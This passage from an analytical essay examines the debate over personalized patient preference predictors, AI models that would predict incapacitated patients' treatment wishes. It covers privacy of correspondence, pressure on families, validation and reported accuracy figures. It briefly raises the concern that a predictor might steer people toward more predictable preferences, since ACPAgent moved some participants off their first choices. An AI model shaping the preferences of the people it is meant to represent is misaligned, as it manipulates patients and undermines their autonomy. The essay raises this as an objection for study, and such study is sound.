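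This is appealing in the case of the needles, and it fits the "endorsed life" view that Wendler developed earlier with Phillips, on which surrogates should continue the kind of life the patient valued. But it departs from the 2024 paper's definition of substituted judgment, which was to choose as the patient would. The patient could also receive a treatment that doctors would have had to let him refuse while he still had capacity. And somebody has to decide which of his reactions are fears and which are values. If S was horrified by the thought of depending on others for food, her husband might call that a deep commitment, while her parents might call it a fear she would have overcome.

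The answer also complicates testing, because researchers usually test a predictor by asking competent people what they would choose in hypothetical situations, and their fears affect their answers. A P4 that disregarded the fear of needles, as the group wants, would score lower for doing so.

### Reading the patient's correspondence

For a patient like S, the best evidence may be in private messages. Berger asked who "ought to have access to texts, personal emails, and other non-public facing correspondence", and whether the wish to serve the patient justifies searching so deeply. Earp and colleagues had argued that a right to privacy includes the right to share, so people can consent in advance and exclude whatever they like, such as posts more than a decade old. A hospital could store the data securely and run the model on its own computers, so that no AI company would receive it. The group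 also suggested a dedicated public or private service. Co-author Walter Sinnott-Armstrong founded and owns Patient Preference Predictors, Inc., as he disclosed in the 2026 paper.

Running the model locally keeps the messages from outside companies, but S might have minded more about her parents reading them. The better a P4 explains its predictions, the more of her correspondence it will reveal to them. In *AI-powered psychotherapy as a model for improving disclosure and substitute judgment*, McFarland points out that patients are more willing to disclose personal information to AI systems, and sees this as promising for surrogate decisions. Such disclosure would also make the records more sensitive.

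Prior consent is the group's preferred solution, but most patients will not have given it. The 2024 paper lists four options for them:

- Rely on consent from the surrogate or next of kin.
- Use only public information that data protection law does not restrict.
- Go ahead without explicit prior consent.
- Do not use a P4.

Earp and colleagues don't choose among these options, which range from building a P4 for every patient to building none for those who never agreed. They say only that hospitals should at first follow the legal and ethical standards of their jurisdiction. In 2026 the group became stricter and asked for explicit consent, from the patient or a proxy, for each type of data. That seems to rule out building a P4 without anyone's permission, at least initially.

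It does not settle the case of S, because her husband and parents want different answers, and whoever controls the permissions could release the material that favours their side. A conscientious surrogate would ask whether S would have wanted anyone to read her messages. The P4 is supposed to predict this kind of preference, but it would have to read her messages to do so.

The options also leave out the people who wrote to S. Her inbox contains details of their illnesses, quarrels and confidences, and her right to share her own information does not obviously extend to theirs. Excluding the messages she received would not be enough, because the messages a patient sends can also reveal other people's information. In the group's own example, John wrote the email, but his relatives and doctors learn from it that Jack's father had a stroke, and Jack has no say under any of the four options. A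 P4 that used only health questionnaires would mostly avoid this problem, but it would have little data if the patient had answered few of them.

### Families and clinicians

The group hopes a P4 would make families feel less alone with the decision. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, think it might make them feel more alone. They describe Ms. P, who has been on a ventilator for almost a week and whose kidneys are failing. Her children do not think dialysis will help her, but the algorithm recommends it. The children would have to work out how Facebook posts from three years ago apply to a situation she never foresaw.

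They also doubt that a P4 would remain advisory. People facing a painful choice may find its direct, numerical answer hard to resist. Courts have given substituted judgment priority over best interests, so a medical team might feel bound by a prediction that looks like the purest form of substituted judgment. This problem would grow as the P4 became more accurate, because the family would have less standing to say that the prediction is wrong or that following it would harm the patient.

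Earp and colleagues reply that using a P4 would be optional. Unless the patient was known to want one, the family could decide how to use its output or ignore it, and those who did use it should receive counselling. An anonymous reviewer of the 2026 paper was not persuaded, and the group printed the dissent in a footnote. The reviewer thought surrogates might feel obliged to use even a voluntary P4, especially if staff became distressed about departing from the patient's supposed preferences, and called the P4 "sort of a Pandora's box", whose influence could spread and be hard to measure. The group agreed that this was possible and proposed starting with small, controlled studies that would record whether people felt pressure to defer.

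The reviewer's argument seems stronger. Being able to decline a prediction protects a family that agrees to decline, but S's husband might want one while her parents refused it. The group also thinks that a prediction that conflicts with the surrogates' view could be useful because it would make them explain themselves, and might reveal that money or their own emotional needs were influencing them. But that benefit depends on putting pressure on surrogates, which optional use is supposed to prevent.

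Families may also know things that the data cannot show. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko, in *Keeping the humans in the loop*, imagine Stephan, a confused patient with sepsis whose doctor is considering an amputation. Seventeen years ago, after learning that he had diabetes, he wrote online that he would rather be dead than blind or immobile. Five years ago he stopped communicating online and began to confide in Emily, his support worker, who told him about advances in prosthetics. Two years ago the birth of a granddaughter gave him new purpose. A P4 built from his emails and posts would reflect his earlier anger but none of these later changes, and Emily could correct its prediction in a few minutes.

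The evidence is less clear on how much patients want their relatives involved. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want. But those patients were told about the failings of surrogates and not those of a P4, and the researchers acknowledge in the 2024 paper that there was no evidence yet on how patients would compare the two.

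In a German survey that Earp and colleagues discuss, anaesthesiologists and internists were generally hesitant about such tools. They worried about unexplained predictions and the loss of individuality in care, though they also expected the tools to bring more objectivity and save some time. Riddle argued that if a P4 is valuable because it does not panic or reason badly under stress, doctors would have to leave the decision to it to get that benefit. Earp and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since a P4 could still add something useful to a decision that doctors help to make. Their reply is plausible, although they concede that keeping doctors involved might sacrifice some of the benefits of automation.

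Some patients have no surrogate, or none who knows them well. The group finds it hard to think of a better way to estimate their wishes than something like a P4. No family would feel pressured, but no one like Emily could point out that the patient's posts were out of date. Another reviewer prompted the group to add that these patients are especially vulnerable and that hospitals would need safeguards for them.

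## 2024 to 2026: can a model represent a patient accurately?

### A feasible tool that nobody had built

The disputes about families and privacy mostly assume that a P4 would predict reasonably well. Earp and colleagues had no direct evidence of this when they proposed it in 2024. They subtitled the paper "Technically Feasible and Ethically Desirable", but in the conclusion they called the proposal "theoretical only" and said they knew of no formal tests. Their indirect evidence was that language models had predicted people's film ratings, their answers to new survey questions and how they wanted a robot to move. They admitted that going from film ratings to life-or-death decisions was "no small leap".

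Critics thought the group put too much faith in the technology. Sharadin negated the subtitle of the group's paper in the title of a reply, *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, and attacked the reasoning behind it. The group had argued that language models are built for prediction, so they should be able to predict medical preferences if given good enough data. Sharadin replied that climate models also make predictions, but no amount of data would enable one to predict what a patient wants. This is a fair objection to the argument as the group stated it. But people write about their values, and language models learn from writing, so the comparison shows only that the group needed evidence that these models can predict preferences.

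The subtitle is defensible if read narrowly, since a hospital could certainly fine-tune a model on a patient's emails and ask it questions. But that doesn't show that the answers would match the patient's wishes, which most readers would take "feasible" to include. The group has since put more emphasis on testing. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues borrowed the title of their 2025 paper, *Let's Build It and Find Out!*, from Meier, one of the commentators, and in 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that experiments would have to settle the technical questions.

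Rzepiński and colleagues wanted certainty that a decision would match the patient's preferences, a standard no experiment could meet. They contrasted the P4 with gene therapies, which rest on known molecular mechanisms. Earp and colleagues answered that no surrogate offers certainty either. That seems right, so the question is how the P4 compares with surrogates.

### Unstable answers and majority views

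Sharadin also pointed out that a language model's answers can change with the politeness, punctuation or word choice of the question. In one case, models gave less accurate information to users who seemed uneducated. Different models respond best to different wordings, and fine-tuning can change which wordings work. A developer who found a reliable wording for one patient's P4 therefore could not assume that it would work for another patient's.

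Earp and colleagues reply that the wording of a question affects people's answers too. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, had already given a reason to doubt this defence: doctors would stop relying on a relative whose view on life support changed with the wording of the question. The group has a better reply, which is that a P4 could combine its answers to many versions of a question, and hospitals could require staff to use wordings that researchers had tested. Software can answer the same question fifty times, which would be unreasonable to ask of a relative. If its answers kept changing, the family would know to ignore them, though consistent answers could still be wrong.

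Starke and Jox also worried that a fine-tuned model might repeat the most common view in its original training data while using the patient's favourite phrases. Earp's group called this a technical problem that could be addressed, since developers can choose how strongly the personal data changes the model. They said any further claim was speculation until someone tested it.

Later evidence suggests that the problem is serious and easy to miss. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) re-examines an earlier project in which Toubia and colleagues used individual survey participants' records to build language-model stand-ins for them. The stand-ins had scored well relative to retest accuracy, which is how often participants reproduced their own earlier answers. In the reanalysis, the language model reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but predicting the average answer to each question for every participant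 reached 92.6%.

The same problem arises in medicine. Earp and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Smucker and colleagues, which found that the most common choice predicted elderly patients' decisions about life-sustaining treatment as well as their chosen surrogates did. A P4 could therefore match surrogates without having learned anything about the individual patient. It would then be wrong about patients with unusual views, the people for whom the group wanted to improve on the PPP. A convincing test has to show that the model is more accurate than always predicting the most common answer, or at least that it can tell one patient from another.

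*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a pilot study, reports that clinical language models differ in their default values and in how much they respond to a patient's stated preferences. When there is little personal data about a patient, a prediction of what that patient would want may therefore also depend on which model the hospital uses.

### The person on social media

Other critics doubted the data that the models would use. Rahimzadeh observed that many people post "only the version of their life they want others to see". Gligorov and Randall added that fear of judgement affects what people say publicly about their preferences, and Rzepiński and colleagues noted that text leaves out gestures and facial expressions.

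Earp and colleagues reply that developers could leave out social media and could add video and sound. They also cite research finding that people who feel able to express their "true self" online post more often and reveal more, so software might identify users whose posts are sincere. But that research relies on people's own reports of feeling authentic, and a sincere post about a divorce is little evidence of whether its writer would want a ventilator.

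Their better reply is that advance care planning has the same problem, although those conversations are at least about treatment. Someone discussing the end of life in front of relatives may play up family or religion and keep quiet about wanting independence.

### Why nobody can check the answer

If S's family follows a prediction and withdraws her feeding tube, she dies and nobody learns whether she would have agreed. If they keep the tube in and she somehow recovers, she can tell them what she thinks now, but the illness may have changed her. Starke and Jox point out that doctors who use AI for diagnosis can at least find out later whether the diagnosis was right. Biller-Andorno and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate language models.

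Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate a P4, but say the same is true of relatives' judgments. They would test it the way researchers already test surrogates, by comparing its predictions with competent people's answers to hypothetical questions. Where possible, they would also study people shortly before they lose capacity, and again if they recover.

This method can show which predictor better reproduces what competent people say, but not whether a healthy person's answer matches what they would want when ill. Herington and Kluger argue that patients are often poor at predicting their own future preferences, and the group acknowledged in 2024 that people may give socially desirable answers to hypothetical questions. These distortions affect every predictor, but perhaps not equally. A model trained on a patient's questionnaire answers can learn the patient's habit of giving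 socially desirable answers, and it would score well by predicting more of them. A wife who predicted what the patient actually wants would be marked wrong whenever that differed from the patient's answer.

The usual figure for surrogates' accuracy also comes from hypothetical scenarios. In a 2006 systematic review, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences about 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues cite this review but write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". For a choice between accepting and refusing treatment, chance is 50%, well below 68%. Their claim is more defensible elsewhere in the paper, where they limit it to cases in which it is unclear which treatment is medically best. The gap between 68% and chance matters because the group argued that a P4 need only be "somewhat more accurate" than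 surrogates to be useful.

### The first tests

Starke and Jox had called the P4 overly optimistic, but they later helped build a similar tool. Their team's prototype, published in *NEJM AI*, had a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Earp and colleagues cite it as early support. It shows that software can roughly match surrogates, but it does not test the method Earp's group proposed, because it was not a fine-tuned language model.

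*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports a similar score for GPT-4. The researchers used discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between treatments with different features. They gave GPT-4 some of a person's choices and had it predict others it had not seen. It was right 70.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 72.7%), and 69.9% when the researchers randomized which sample questions it received. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off. GPT-4 did better when the options differed more noticeably, so it may be least accurate on close decisions, where a family most needs help.

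A follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), reports that GPT-4 rated its own confidence at 75.6 after one sample question and about 79 after three or five. The two studies are not directly comparable, but a confidence of 79 would be far too high if accuracy were the 53% found in the earlier study. The group wants a P4 to give families a confidence level with its predictions, and these results suggest that developers shouldn't rely only on the model's own rating.

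Giving a model examples doesn't always improve its predictions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should get a kidney, but the models showed little or no consistent improvement in predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict the person's decisions, but the language models failed to extract it from a prompt.

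The highest score, 86.7%, comes from a different kind of test. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in four workshops to train ACPAgent, a prototype that would act as their proxy in advance care planning. The score is how often participants and the system agreed, and NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports it as an early result for the P4 project. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warned in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* against treating it as "a success metric", because people may simply go along with an agreeable machine.

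In about 12% of cases, ACPAgent opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then accepted its reasoning. If the 86.7% figure includes those cases, the system matched people's first choices only about three-quarters of the time. These changes of mind also give some support to a moral objection from Sharadin, that a system rewarded for accurate predictions may learn to make people's preferences easier to predict. The objection fits a tool that people train while they can still change their minds, though it seems odd for a patient who is already unconscious.

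### What the 85% figure means

Earp and colleagues take their most impressive number from a study outside medicine, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, then had a language model use the transcripts to predict how each person would answer the General Social Survey, a long questionnaire on social attitudes. Earp and colleagues write that if a P4 reached "something like 85% accuracy", it would be much better than most surrogates.

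But the 85% is a ratio. The simulations matched about 69% of people's answers, and the people matched about 81% of their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing 69 by 81 gives 0.85. This adjustment is reasonable because no model can be expected to predict a person's answers more reliably than that person repeats them. But the 68% for surrogates has not been adjusted this way. The table shows it with the same adjustment, using the invented assumption that patients are as consistent about treatment as Park's participants were about social attitudes.

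| Predictor | Raw accuracy | People's own consistency | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park's simulations, social survey | 69% | 81% | 85% |
| Surrogates, treatment choices | 68% | 81% (assumed) | 84% |

On either measure the apparent advantage almost disappears, so the 85% gives no reason to expect a P4 to be more accurate than a patient's relatives. This does not show that the simulations and the surrogates are equally accurate, because they answered different questions with different numbers of options.

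Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, also reads the figure as if the simulations had been right that often, but thinks a P4 would almost certainly be less accurate than Park's model, because it would be fine-tuned on a patient's records, whereas Park's model had the whole interview in its prompt. The kidney study gives some reason to doubt this, since the method trained on the examples did better there than the one that only had them in its prompt.

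### From a prediction to a decision

A P4 would only advise surrogates, so even an accurate one would help patients only if surrogates decided better with it. As an invented example, if surrogates alone chose correctly between accepting and refusing treatment in 68 of 100 cases, and a model did so in 80, then surrogates who switched to the model's answer in a random quarter of the cases where they disagreed with it would be right in 71 on average, a gain of three instead of 12. If they always switched, they would be right in 80, but the model's answer would then determine every decision.

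Starke and Jox expect something close to that. They think surrogates could not realistically disregard a predictor known to be more accurate than they are, so the predictor would in practice make the decision. A convincing test of the P4 would therefore measure the accuracy of surrogates with the P4, surrogates without it, and the P4 alone.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani argues that a P4 would be of little use even if it worked as designed. The main example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. In one version, she had written to a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but it would be unnecessary because her family would learn more from the message itself,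 including when she wrote it and to whom. In the other version, she had never written anything relevant. The P4 would then fill the gap from its general training and might still sound like her, which would be unhelpful and possibly misleading.

Conflicting evidence makes it harder to represent a patient accurately. Alice might have spent years repeating her church's opposition to withdrawing life support, then recently admitted her doubts to one friend. A fine-tuned model would tend to favour the view she expressed more often. Marchegiani instead proposes a Patient Preference Retriever, which would search Alice's records and show her statements on both sides, with dates and sources. Her family would then have to weigh them. Marchegiani concedes that the retriever would expose more of her private life than a P4.

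This is a strong argument against fine-tuning on a patient's old messages, but Earp and colleagues also proposed versions of the P4 that would learn from answers the patient gave in advance. Marchegiani says the family should read those answers, or the patient should have spent the time on an advance directive. That works if one of the answers covers the situation, but often none will. A patient might have said they would accept two weeks on a ventilator with a good chance of recovery but refuse it with a poor one. Those answers are relevant to a decision about dialysis with middling odds, but they don't settle it, so someone still has to infer what the patient would want. GPT-4's results on held-back questions suggest that a model can sometimes make that inference.

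So evidence can be useful without settling the question. Marchegiani partly allows for this in a footnote, accepting that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question but asking that its advantage over the retriever be large enough to justify the loss of transparency. Less transparency is lost when the patient's answers are in the prompt, because the family can read them beside the prediction. An experiment could give surrogates those answers without the model, which would be unnecessary if they did as well as it did.

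None of this helps S, who answered no questions. For her, the choice is still between reading what she wrote and guessing.

### Advance directives and cost

Mertes called the P4 a "detour" and thought the money would do more good if spent on advance directives. Sharadin would go further and require a directive for publicly subsidized non-emergency care. Starke and Jox favour comprehensive advance care planning, which they say has amply proven effective.

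Earp and colleagues counter that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to complete advance directives, and that a review by Morrison and colleagues found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Directives also go out of date and fail to anticipate the situation that arises, whereas a P4 could use recent information and respond to new circumstances.

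The low uptake of directives was a good argument for the original P4, which could have used emails people had already written, but it is a much weaker argument for a P4 that needs answers in advance. Earp and colleagues conceded in 2024 that surveys for a P4 would probably meet the same barriers as directives. The project has nonetheless moved in that direction. NUS Medicine now describes the P4 as a "patient co-pilot" that learns what matters to someone through structured scenarios. People who put off writing a directive may also put off training a co-pilot, unless it is easier or more appealing.

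Mertes's objection therefore applies more strongly to the newer design, though it no longer requires a choice between predictions and planning, because the P4 has become a form of advance planning. Its advantage over a directive would be that it could apply a few answers to situations the patient never considered. It would be worth paying for if it did that better than a relative reading the same answers, or if more people used it.

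The critics also asked how accurate a P4 must be to justify the resources it requires, which Ballantyne and Style listed as data security, regulation, staff training and patients' time. Biller-Andorno and colleagues thought a P4 should clearly outperform surrogates before anyone used it to challenge them or settle their disputes. Earp and colleagues now accept that greater accuracy would be the strongest argument for a P4, but argue that one no more accurate than a typical surrogate could still work faster, ease families' distress and help patients who have no surrogate. They expect each use to be cheap once the system exists, and note that companies are already developing the underlying simulation technology for other purposes. That work would reduce the cost of the software, but not of testing it with patients or collecting their answers. Earp's group says it would welcome a formal cost–benefit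 analysis.
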